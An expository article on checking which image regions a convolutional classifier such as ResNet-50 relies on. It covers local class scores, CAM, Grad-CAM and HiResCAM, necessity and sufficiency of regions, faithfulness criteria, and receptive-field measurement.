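# Approximating a convolutional network's input features to check spatial evidence for its predictions

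## What has to be shown before a region counts as evidence

A convolutional neural network learns from a large collection of labelled images how to assign a new image to one of a fixed list of classes. It can give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a classifier that recognises a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it will do well on any test set full of such photographs, so the fault doesn't show in its accuracy. To find such faults, we need to identify approximately which image properties the network responds to, then check on the image itself which regions the prediction depends on.

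### From pixels to logits

ResNet-50 is a convenient running example. It is a residual network, in which each block of layers learns a correction to its input instead of a fresh output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced this family of networks.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small array of learned weights. The layer slides every filter across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and, in the usual design, sets negative totals to zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write this operation as

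$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^{\top} x_{i,j},\, 0)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch of input around location $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$. The output of one filter over all locations is a *channel*, a two-dimensional array with one value per location. The property of the image to which a channel responds, perhaps an edge or a patch of fur, is a *feature*. A feature can also belong to a direction across several channels, meaning a particular weighted mixture of them.

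In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a 224-pixel image loses half its width and height five times on its way through the network, and ends up 7 locations wide and 7 high. The output of the last convolutional layer is the *feature grid*. Each of its 49 locations, or *cells*, carries a vector of 2,048 channel values, none of them negative. *Global average pooling* then replaces each channel by its mean over the 49 cells, and a linear layer turns the 2,048 means into 1,000 class scores. The raw score for class $c$ is its *logit*:

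$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j,k}\right)$$

Here $w_{ck}$ is the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. Lin and his co-authors, who proposed global average pooling, gave each class its own channel, which could be read directly as a map of confidence in that class. ResNet-50 also averages its channels, but any of its 2,048 channels can count for or against any class. In both designs, averaging "sums out the spatial information", as Lin and colleagues put it, so each logit is a single number with no location attached. Finding out where it came from requires going back to the grid.

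PyTorch's code returns logits, which the softmax converts to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. A class's probability therefore depends on the other classes' logits too, so it is safer to record both the logit and the probability when covering parts of an image. Suppose there are only two classes, "shovel" with a logit of 6 and "broom" with a logit of 5. The probability of "shovel" is then 73%. If covering a region raises "broom" to 7 and leaves "shovel" at 6, the probability of "shovel" drops to 27%, even though the region contributed nothing to the "shovel" logit.

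Researchers should also record which version of ResNet-50 they use. PyTorch places three of the five downsampling steps one convolution later than the original design does, and it supplies two sets of trained weights, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9% on the thousand-class ImageNet benchmark. A finding about one set of weights may not hold for the other.

### A claim in three parts

A claim of the form "the network predicted class *c* because of feature *f* in region *R*" combines three assertions that can fail separately. The first is that the information that raised the score for *c* came from *R*. The second is that the network responded to *f* and not to something else in *R*. The third is that the prediction would have been different without *f* in *R*.

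*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of explaining why a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A conventional heatmap, which colours pixels by their estimated influence on the score, marks a place in the photograph but doesn't show why that place should suggest a shovel. The researchers' method, also called CRAFT, finds recurring directions among the network's channels and illustrates each with the image crops that express it most strongly. For the astronaut it found two, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". The ski pants may help explain the mistake, because photographs of shovels often show people clearing snow, and people clearing snow often wear ski trousers.

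That is a good hypothesis about content, but still a hypothesis, because people gave the name "ski pants" to a set of crops, and "thick pale fabric with folds" might fit them equally well. As for dependence, CRAFT estimates the importance of each direction with Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies as the strength of that direction varies inside the network. A direct test would be to change the astronaut's trousers in the photograph, leave the ground alone, and see whether the logit for "shovel" falls.

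The location an explanation gives also needs its own check, even when the explanation includes concepts. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), which compares CRAFT with the heatmap method Grad-CAM on convolutional classifiers, notes that CRAFT uses Grad-CAM as its backbone. If Grad-CAM puts the influence in the wrong place, a concept map built on it may do the same.

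Heatmaps are meant to show where the evidence for a prediction lies, and they differ a good deal in how well they pick out the pixels the prediction depends on. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran twelve heatmap methods on a standard set of bird photographs, set the pixels that each method ranked highest to zero, and recorded the drop in the classifier's confidence. The drop was 0.177 for Grad-CAM, about twice the 0.088 for EigenCAM.

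### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A prediction can depend on a region in two ways. The region is *necessary* if removing it changes the prediction, and *sufficient* if the region alone preserves it. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) define both properties precisely for sets of pixels. A set is sufficient if the top class stays the same when everything outside the set is masked, and necessary if the top class changes when only the set is masked. In each case, they also require that no smaller subset pass the same test. They call a set complete when it is both sufficient and necessary.

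A region can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. In a photograph of two chainsaws, either saw may be enough for the prediction "chain saw", and then neither is necessary. We also cannot assume that every sufficient region overlaps with every necessary one, because showing a classifier more of the original image can undo a correct answer. If it never did, the two would have to overlap, since otherwise removing the necessary region would leave the sufficient one in full view and the class would survive. Kelly and Chockler reduced a photograph of a ladybird to a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 still classified as a ladybird. Adding a handful of pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to a young newt, even though ResNet-50 classified the whole photograph as a ladybird.

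Their measurements also suggest that sufficiency is easy to achieve when it only requires preserving the top class. Averaged over three networks (ResNet-50, the smaller convolutional MobileNet, and Swin, a vision transformer), the sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image, while restoring the original confidence required about 53%. In one photograph of a washbasin, "washbasin" remained the top class when only the sufficient set was kept, but its confidence was 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image, so it is hard to call those pixels the evidence for the prediction.

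A graded definition avoids some of this. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) fills the removed part with samples from a chosen reference distribution and averages the output. A region is sufficient, within a tolerance, if the average stays close to the original output when the rest of the input is replaced. It is necessary if replacing the region brings the average close to the model's output when the *whole* input is a random sample. This is a much stricter test of necessity than a change of top class. It also makes explicit that "removing" a region always means putting something else there, which simpler definitions tend to hide. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues had already noticed, in experiments with their software library for *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), that the colour of the covering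 box affects which features appear important.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two common ways of scoring it, both from work on text classifiers. Write $s(x)$ for the score of the predicted class on input $x$, $x^{R}$ for the input with only $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with $R$ removed:

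$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency loss, meaning the score falls little when only the region is kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls a lot when the region is removed. Comprehensiveness therefore measures how necessary a region is. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose the full photograph of two chainsaws scores 0.90. Region A is one whole saw. It scores 0.85 alone, and the image scores 0.80 without it. Region B is a strip that cuts across both saws. It scores 0.40 alone, and the image scores 0.30 without it. A is better by sufficiency, with a loss of 0.05 against 0.50, but B is better by comprehensiveness, with a drop of 0.60 against 0.10.

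Neither answer is wrong, because the criteria test different claims. Anyone who writes "the network relied on this region" therefore has to state and justify which comparison images they used, what change in the score they counted as support, and how they combined the results, because a faithfulness score is nearly worthless without that information.

### Three things one can approximate

In this field, "approximation" refers to at least three different tasks, and an error figure for one of them is of little use in judging the others.

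The smallest target is a single feature, which one approximates with a description made of example images, a synthetic image or words. The description is wrong to the extent that it fails to predict the feature's value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, states the general principle that someone given a faithful explanation should be better at guessing what the model will do with similar inputs. If a channel is described as responding to ski trousers, someone who has only that description should be able to guess whether the channel's value will be high or low on a new image. The guess can be wrong because the channel is active where there are no ski trousers, or because it stays near zero where there are some. A gallery of the strongest responses can't reveal the second error, because every image in it activates the channel.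 The test images must therefore include some that fit the description, regardless of how the channel responds to them, as well as a random sample. None of them should have been used to produce the description. Fel and colleagues gather images by the class the network predicted, because a collection of correctly classified images would leave out the biases and failures one is looking for.

CRAFT approximates a matrix of channel values, $A$, by a product $UW^{\top}$ of two smaller matrices without negative entries, and it minimises the squared error of this approximation. A small error means that the directions in $W$ reconstruct the channel values well, but it doesn't show whether "ski pants" is the right name for one of those directions.

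The feature grid as a whole is a larger target. *Inversion* approximates it with an image: one searches for a picture whose feature grid matches that of the original. Grün and colleagues put inversion in the same family as the synthesis of images that activate one chosen unit as strongly as possible, and the algorithms are indeed similar, but a synthetic image of the latter kind describes a feature while an inversion describes what the network retained of one particular photograph. If $g$ is the part of the network up to the grid, $x$ the photograph and $x'$ the reconstruction, the natural error is

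$$\frac{\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(x)\rVert^2}$$

The error between the features of the photograph and those of its reconstruction has to be measured on the photograph whose prediction is in dispute. The pixel difference between the two images measures how much of the photograph can be recovered, which is a separate question. A 224-pixel colour image consists of 150,528 numbers and the feature grid of 100,352, so more than one image may fit a given grid. The search for a matching image also needs strong constraints to produce anything a person can recognise, so a convincing detail may come from the constraints. When a method trains a second network to do the inversion in one step, the error has to be measured on photographs outside that network's training set.

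The most ambitious target is the entire network, which one can approximate with a simpler network that is easier to follow, such as one that scores small patches of the image separately and averages the results. Error here means disagreement with the original network. Accuracy is a poor substitute because two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images can disagree on as many as 40% if their mistakes fall on different images. The comparison should use images similar to those the original will process in use and include some it gets wrong. If the simpler network is meant to predict what happens when someone covers part of an image, the comparison must also include covered images. Some approximations, such as those fitted by the method LIME, are meant to match the model only near one input, so one should measure their error there.

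A claim about region *R* concerns what the original network used, and even perfect agreement between its outputs and a simpler network's would not establish that. The simpler network could reach the same answer from the fish while the original reached it from the fingers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match.

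### The order of work

The first step is to compute local class scores, which are class scores computed from one cell at a time. This step takes the least work because it requires only arithmetic on the feature grid and the linear layer's weights, and an evidence map of the scores usually narrows the search to part of the grid. The next step is to trace the high-scoring cells back to pixels, because a cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect it, extends well beyond the 32-pixel square directly beneath it. Features are worth describing only after this, and only those that contribute most to the score in the relevant cells, since checking one prediction doesn't require describing all 2,048 channels. Inversion and small-patch networks can provide an additional check along the way. Changing the image comes last because a good alteration requires a definite hypothesis. To test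 "ski pants", for example, one has to know which pixels to replace and what to put there instead.

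## Reading class scores off the feature grid

ResNet-50 averages its channels over the feature grid before it applies the linear layer, but the reverse order gives the same logits. One can apply the linear layer to each cell's channel values separately, which gives 1,000 class scores per cell, and average afterwards. To see this, move the sum over cells to the outside of the formula for the logit. The constant $b_c$ can go inside the average, because the mean of 49 copies of $b_c$ is $b_c$:

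$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j,k}\right) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\underbrace{\left(b_c + \sum_k w_{ck} f_{i,j,k}\right)}_{s_c(i,j)}$$

The term $s_c(i,j)$ is the *local class score* of class $c$ in cell $(i,j)$. The 49 local scores of one class, laid out over the image, form its *evidence map*. This step involves no approximation, so the mean of the map should equal the network's logit for that class up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake.

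*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) calls the full set of local scores a dense readout and tests what happens when the last stage of the network is not linear. Karjauv trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, once with the usual linear layer and once with a three-layer nonlinear classifier. The two versions were almost equally accurate on whole images, at 70.5% and 71.4%, but the correct class had the highest score in 52.8% of the cells on the object with the linear version and 16.3% with the nonlinear one. One can still apply a nonlinear classifier to single cells, but the scores no longer average to the logit. Karjauv suggests that such a classifier may rely on combinations of features that appear only after pooling.

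### Strong evidence in a few cells

A small object can lose to a widespread background texture when local scores are averaged. Suppose class A has a local score of 12 in two cells and 1 in the other 47, while class B scores 2 everywhere. The logit for A is $(2 \times 12 + 47 \times 1)/49 = 1.45$ and the logit for B is 2, so B wins, even though A is 10 points ahead in two cells. A would need to score 12 in five cells to win.

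The evidence map for A would highlight the two cells where A scores 12, but the network predicted B because B leads by one point in each of the other 47 cells. Subtracting B's map from A's gives +10 in two cells and −1 in 47, with a mean of −0.55. If A and B are the only classes, that mean gives A a probability of 37%. Converting each cell's scores to probabilities before averaging would give 30%, so the scores must be averaged first to reproduce the network's output.

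### Why only differences between classes matter

Subtracting 2 from every local score of both classes leaves A with 10 in two cells and −1 elsewhere, and B with 0 everywhere. The logits become −0.55 and 0, but the probabilities do not change, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. B is still the predicted class, but its evidence map is now blank.

The amount subtracted can vary from cell to cell. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that adding any map to the evidence maps leaves the probabilities unchanged, as long as the same map is added for every class. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show how such a map can arise from the weights. Adding a constant $\delta$ to one channel's weight for every class raises every logit by $\delta$ times the channel's mean,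 so the probabilities stay the same, but it also raises every evidence map by $\delta$ times the channel's value in each cell. Two networks could therefore give the same probabilities for every image but produce quite different heatmaps for the same class.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by modifying a classifier to add the same quantity to all its logits. The change badly distorted a heatmap meant to locate a soccer ball when the heatmap was computed from the logits, but had no effect when it was computed from the probabilities.

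The remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's, which cancels anything the two share. Setpal and Liu call the result a ContrastiveCAM. The differences between class $c$ and every class $d$ determine the probability of $c$ completely:

$$p_c = \left(\sum_{d}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\bigl[s_c(i,j)-s_d(i,j)\bigr]\right)\right)^{-1}$$

The map depends on which class is chosen for comparison. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the body of the fish might dominate the map of "tench" minus "accordion" but largely cancel out in the map of "tench" minus "goldfish". If the network made a mistake, the correct class is the natural comparison. Otherwise, the runner-up is a sensible default. Setpal and Liu also define a version that subtracts the average map of all classes, which is convenient but gives a less specific comparison.

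Oh and Noh instead train a second linear layer on the same feature grid, with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so that training penalizes a shift common to all classes. In one test, they multiplied bird photographs by the heatmap and measured how far ResNet-50's confidence fell. The average drop was 44% with ordinary maps and 14% with maps from the second layer. This is a large improvement, but the second layer did not make the prediction being checked, so its map can't replace one from the layer that did.

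Because local scores are additive, one can also sum them over any group of cells. Setpal and Liu summed them over the object and over its background for a ResNet-50 trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, every waterbird was by water and every landbird was on land. On average, the background accounted for 46% of the prediction score. When the birds appeared in the other habitat, accuracy fell from 98% to 41%, worse than guessing.

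### CAM and Grad-CAM

Heatmaps of this kind are older than the concern about shifts. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced *class activation mapping*, or CAM, which computes

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{ck} f_{i,j,k} = s_c(i,j) - b_c$$

CAM is thus the evidence map without the class constant. Zhou and colleagues set the constants to zero because they had little effect on accuracy. Leaving out $b_c$ changes every cell in a class's map by the same amount, so the pattern within that map is unaffected. But the constants differ between classes, so leaving them out can change which class scores highest in a cell. *CAPE* (2024) restores them for this reason. The usual way of displaying CAM also drops negative values and rescales each map separately, so a map that peaks at 2 can look as bright as one that peaks at 12. *CAPE* points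 out that this makes the maps of different classes impossible to compare.

Comparing the maps for different classes is often the most informative use of CAM. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" was strongest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part.

CAM requires average pooling followed by a linear layer. To use it on older networks such as VGG, a convolutional network that ends in several fully connected layers, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain, usually at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by using gradients in place of the weights. The gradient of a logit with respect to a channel value is the rate at which the logit changes as that value changes. Grad-CAM averages the gradient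 over all cells, uses the average as the channel's weight and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial f_{i,j,k}}, \qquad G_c(i,j) = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{ck} f_{i,j,k}\right)$$

In ResNet-50 the gradient is $w_{ck}/49$ in every cell, so averaging it changes nothing. Applied to the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM is therefore CAM divided by 49, with the negative values removed. When Selvaraju and colleagues kept the negative values, the error in locating objects with VGG rose from 60% to 75%. But removing them hides the cells that count against a class, which are also needed to account for a prediction.

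In networks whose last layer has a separate weight for every channel at every location, averaging the gradient across locations can make Grad-CAM most strongly highlight a location that lowered the class score. Suppose a channel has a value of 4 in the left cell and 1 in the right, and the last layer multiplies the left value by −1 and the right by +3. The left cell lowers the score by 4 and the right cell raises it by 3. The average gradient is +1, so Grad-CAM assigns 4 to the left cell, which lowered the score, and only 1 to the right cell, which raised it.

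*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) avoids this by multiplying each channel value by its own gradient before summing over channels. For any network that ends in one linear layer, the values in the resulting map add up to exactly the logit minus the bias term. With several fully connected layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has that guarantee.

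In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) measured how wrong the maps can be. They trained a version of VGG whose first fully connected layer did not use the lower part of the last convolutional layer's output, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the prediction. The right class was still among the model's five highest scores for 87% of images. They then gave it images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. On average, the invisible part held about 22% of the magnitude of the Grad-CAM map and none of the magnitude of the HiResCAM map.

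Such errors would be hard to notice by eye. Draelos and Carin asked crowd workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for a residual network modified so that the two differ. For 18 of 20 object classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be focused on the named object, although only HiResCAM matched the network's arithmetic. If the network recognised a train by the tracks, a correct map should highlight the tracks, so a map that fits the object closely may make the network look better than it is.

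### What the cells of trained classifiers contain

Karjauv computed local scores for five pretrained ImageNet classifiers, all with average pooling and a 7-by-7 grid. EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional, Swin is a transformer whose self-attention layers pass information between locations according to their content, and MaxViT combines convolution with attention. ImageNet supplies bounding boxes for the labelled objects, and Karjauv counted a cell as foreground if it contained any pixel of a box. Karjauv then tested whether the true class had the highest local score in a cell, first on the original photographs, then with everything outside the boxes covered, and then with everything inside them covered.

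| Network | Accuracy on whole images | True class top in at least one foreground cell | Share of foreground cells where it is top | True class top in at least one background cell | The same with the object erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4% | 93.7% | 44.0% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 94.3% | 33.7% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7% | 94.7% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
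| Swin | 83.1% | 94.2% | 75.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 84.7% | 94.8% | 77.3% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

For ResNet-50, the true class ranked first in at least one foreground cell in 94.3% of images, compared with an accuracy of 80.3% on whole images. The first figure is higher partly because a box that covers thirty cells gives the true class thirty chances to rank first. Top-5 accuracy on whole images, which allows five guesses from the pooled scores, was similar at 95.1%.

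For ResNet-50, the true class scored highest in only 33.7% of the foreground cells. Some of the shortfall is due to the boxes, which include background in their corners and count cells that they barely touch. The true class can also have the highest average score without ranking first in any cell, if it is a close second in all of them and a different wrong class comes first in each. The share was 52.8% for ResNet-18, a less accurate network of the same family. Covering the background only lowered ResNet-50's share to 33.5%, so on average the local predictions on the object don't depend much on the surroundings.

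To find a shortcut such as the angler's fingers, one would look at the background cells. In ResNet-50, the true class scored highest in at least one background cell in 34.5% of images, and in 28.7% when the object was covered. In Swin, covering the object lowered the rate from 89.2% to 35.8%. Most of Swin's correct answers in the background therefore depended on the object being visible elsewhere in the image, as one would expect if attention had carried the evidence to those cells. Background scores can depend on the object in convolutional networks too, since EfficientNet's rate also fell by more than half. In either kind of network, a high score in a background cell is not enough to show that the background produced it.

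Scores that persist after the object is removed are better evidence that a model relies on context. Karjauv found several classes whose scores almost always persist. For "basketball", the true class still ranked first somewhere in the background in 96% of images for Swin and 98% for MaxViT, and those cells often showed players or the court. However, a classifier has no "none of these" class, so one of the 1,000 classes must score highest even in a cell that shows only sky. Discarding low-scoring cells helps only a little. One threshold lowered ConvNeXt's background rate from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also lowered the share of correct foreground cells from 58.3% to 54.1%.

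In some classes, covering the object made ResNet-50 find it in the background more often. The rate rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 32.7% to 55.1% for the tench. The context may take over when the object disappears, which for the tench would fit the explanation about fingers, but a small experiment by Karjauv suggests that the cover itself can also have an effect. In a photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 scored the cells on the web highest for "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider, some of them switched to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and the cells still scored highest for "spider web". Covering the same area of this spiderless picture made them switch again, and changing the colour of the cover made no difference. The cover itself caused the switch, at least in this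 photograph, so the 28.7% figure may include effects of covering as well as of context.

Karjauv also asked whether a network can learn to tell objects apart cell by cell if each training image has only one label. Each training image showed three to five geometric symbols, and the label named one at random. On new images, ResNet-18 matched the chosen label about 26% of the time, the best possible rate without knowing which symbol had been picked. Yet 94% of its foreground cells gave the class of a symbol that was there. Labels for whole images can evidently be enough to produce accurate local scores, at least for simple shapes on plain backgrounds.

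### How much to make of a correct cell

ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. In Karjauv's test, ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of them correctly, but the true class scored highest in at least one cell for 38.9%. At least 31.7% of the photographs were therefore misclassified even though the true class scored highest somewhere in the grid. Karjauv takes this as a sign that many of the failures arise in the averaging, while the evidence is still present in the grid.

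The grid has 49 chances to name the right class, so it could sometimes succeed without recognizing anything. If each cell picked one of the 1,000 classes at random, the right one would turn up in 4.8% of images, which is too few to explain the result. But random guessing is too weak a baseline, because even a poor classifier does better. ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy on the same photographs was 24.8%, which shows how much of the gain can come from simply allowing five answers per image. The grid still does better by 14 points, but it may also have named more than five classes.

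A fairer test would count the different classes that rank first in at least one cell of the grid, say twelve, and check whether the true class is among the twelve highest logits for the whole image. The grid adds information only if it contains the true class more often than that list does. A second test could measure false alarms by counting how often the label of a different photograph appears in the grid. Karjauv reports neither figure. ImageNet-A also has no bounding boxes to confirm that the correct cell was on the object.

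The 38.9% figure is the highest accuracy possible for any rule that answers with the top class of one of the cells. Reaching it would require picking a correct cell every time there was one, so the figure does not mean that a better way of combining the cells would achieve that accuracy. When someone checks a single prediction, a cell where the predicted class scores far above its rival deserves attention, whether or not the cell lies on the object.

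The scores divide the logit exactly among cells, but not among regions of the image, because the cells' receptive fields overlap. For the masked VGG network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the HiResCAM map was blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the prediction. Pixels in the band between could still affect it through cells higher up.

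## Tracing a cell of the feature grid back to pixels

Pixels well outside a cell's 32-pixel square can affect its values, so a bright cell over an angler's hand doesn't show that the hand produced the score. How far away these pixels can be depends on the network's layers and what it learned in training.

### The full receptive field

Computing the width of a receptive field requires keeping track of two numbers. One is the width itself, $r$, in pixels. The other is the accumulated stride, $j$, the distance in pixels between neighbouring locations in the current layer. Both start at 1, and a layer with kernel size $k$ and stride $s$ changes them to

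$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = j \cdot s$$

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from images, works through the first layers of a small network this way. A 3-by-3 convolution with stride 1 gives $r = 3$. A 3-by-3 pooling layer with stride 2 raises $r$ to 5 and $j$ to 2. The next 3-by-3 convolution raises $r$ to 9, adding four pixels instead of two because its neighbouring inputs are two pixels apart.

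In ResNet-50, many layers have a kernel size of 1 and so add nothing to the width. The network also has shortcuts that skip layers, but Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that only the path with the widest field matters, provided all paths are centred on the same pixels. That leaves the first convolution, one pooling layer and sixteen 3-by-3 convolutions in four stages:

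| Part of ResNet-50 | $j$ at the end | $r$ in torchvision | $r$ in the original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-by-7 convolution, stride 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3-by-3 max pooling, stride 2 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Stage 1, three 3-by-3 convolutions | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Stage 2, four | 8 | 91 | 99 |
| Stage 3, six | 16 | 267 | 291 |
| Stage 4, three | 32 | 427 | 483 |

The two versions differ because torchvision downsamples later. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50*, it downsamples in a 3-by-3 convolution instead of the 1-by-1 convolution before it. In the original, $j$ has therefore already doubled when the 3-by-3 convolution adds its $2j$ pixels. This adds an extra 8, 16 and 32 pixels at the start of stages 2, 3 and 4, which accounts for the difference of 56.

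Both fields are wider than the photograph. Araujo and colleagues also derive where each field lies. With torchvision's padding, the fields of the seven cells in a row are centred at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on to 192. The first cell's field therefore covers pixels 0 to 213 and misses only the last ten. The cells in the top row and the left column each miss such a strip, but every other cell can depend on every pixel in the image. The usual overlay is slightly misplaced, because it puts the middle of the first cell's square at about pixel 16, half a cell to the right of and below the centre of its field.

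### The effective receptive field

Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more routes to the cell than pixels near its edge. In one dimension, with three layers of filters three pixels wide, seven pixels can reach the output, by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that as layers accumulate, this pattern approaches a Gaussian bell curve. For $n$ layers with stride 1 and equal weights, its standard deviation is

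$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

while the full field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. With 3-by-3 filters, ten layers give a $\sigma$ of 2.6 pixels and a full field of 21. Forty layers give 5.2 and 81. Four times the depth therefore doubles the width of the region with most of the influence, the *effective receptive field*, and roughly quadruples the full field. A similar argument applies to random weights, and Luo and colleagues measured nearly the predicted growth in untrained networks.

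When Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label street scenes pixel by pixel, the diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 pixels to about 150. This was still much smaller than its full field, which was 505 pixels wide.

Later measurements on trained classifiers do not show the effective field growing with depth. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, fitted Gaussians to the effective fields of torchvision's residual networks. For ResNet-50, $\sigma$ was 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. It was about 60 for both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, although their full fields are 971 and 1,451 pixels wide. ResNet-18, the shallowest of the group, had a wider effective field than ResNet-50, with a $\sigma$ of about 75. Depth is therefore a poor guide to a trained network's effective field, so one has to measure it.

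For ResNet-50, $\sigma$ is about 64 pixels, twice the width of a cell's square. If the fitted Gaussian is right, less than 5% of the central cell's influence comes from the square beneath it, counting only the part of the Gaussian that falls on the photograph. A square centred on the cell's receptive field would have to be nearly 120 pixels wide to contain half of that influence.

To measure the effective field, one runs an image through the network, sets the gradient to 1 at the chosen cell and 0 at all others, and backpropagates to the pixels. Kim and colleagues start from the cell's average channel value, $F$, and compute

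$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{3}\sum_{z}\frac{\partial F^{(n)}}{\partial I^{(n)}_{xyz}}\right)$$

where $I^{(n)}$ is image $n$ and $z$ runs over its three colour channels. They set negative values to zero for each image before averaging, since positive and negative gradients from different images would otherwise cancel. The average has to include many images because the gradient from a single one is sparse and irregular.

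To check a particular prediction, it makes sense to replace $F$ with the cell's local score for the predicted class minus its score for the rival. Most of the 2,048 channels may contribute little to that difference, and those that matter could have a narrower or wider field than the average channel. The measurement should also use images like the one in dispute. When Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on another dataset and measured it on that dataset's images, $\sigma$ changed from 65 by 62 pixels to 57 by 59.

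Individual pixels in such a map mean little because a 3-by-3 filter that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels more often than their neighbours. Over several layers, this uneven coverage produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradients. Kim and colleagues found the pattern even in gradients of the network's final output. The map therefore needs some smoothing before anyone reads a location from it. Gradients also measure only the effect of tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of removing an object.

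### Projecting a cell onto the image

*Bilinear upsampling*, the standard way to enlarge a heatmap, fills in each pixel by interpolating between the nearest cells. It uses nothing about the network except the size of the grid, and it assumes that a cell's value belongs to the pixels around its square. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) points out that transposing the grid would break this assumption. In ResNet-50, shuffling all 49 cells just before average pooling would not change any logit, but the enlarged heatmap would show the evidence in different places. An ordinary convolutional network keeps its cells in order, so the heatmap is usually centred in roughly the right area, but its smoothness makes it look much more precise than it is.

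Carmichael and colleagues studied networks that classify images by comparing cells with stored examples of object parts, such as the head of a blue jay. The usual display draws a box around the highest 5% of the enlarged map. But in most of the networks used in earlier work, each cell could depend on the entire image, and even in VGG-19, which had the smallest receptive fields, a cell could depend on about 70% of the image on average. Carmichael and colleagues instead mark the cell's whole receptive field, which leaves out no pixel that could affect the cell. For ResNet-50 this would mean marking nearly the whole photograph every time, so they also redesigned the networks to have smaller receptive fields.

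*Gaussian upsampling* is a compromise between the two. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, spread each cell's value over the image in a Gaussian as wide as the measured effective field, then added up the results. They used VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has a 14-by-14 grid and a $\sigma$ of about 32 pixels. To compare heatmaps, they kept the half of the pixels that each map ranked highest, masked the rest, and measured how much confidence the network lost:

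| Heatmap | Loss with bilinear upsampling | Loss with Gaussian upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.9% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.6% | 47.8% |
| Channel value times its own gradient | 79.2% | 39.9% |

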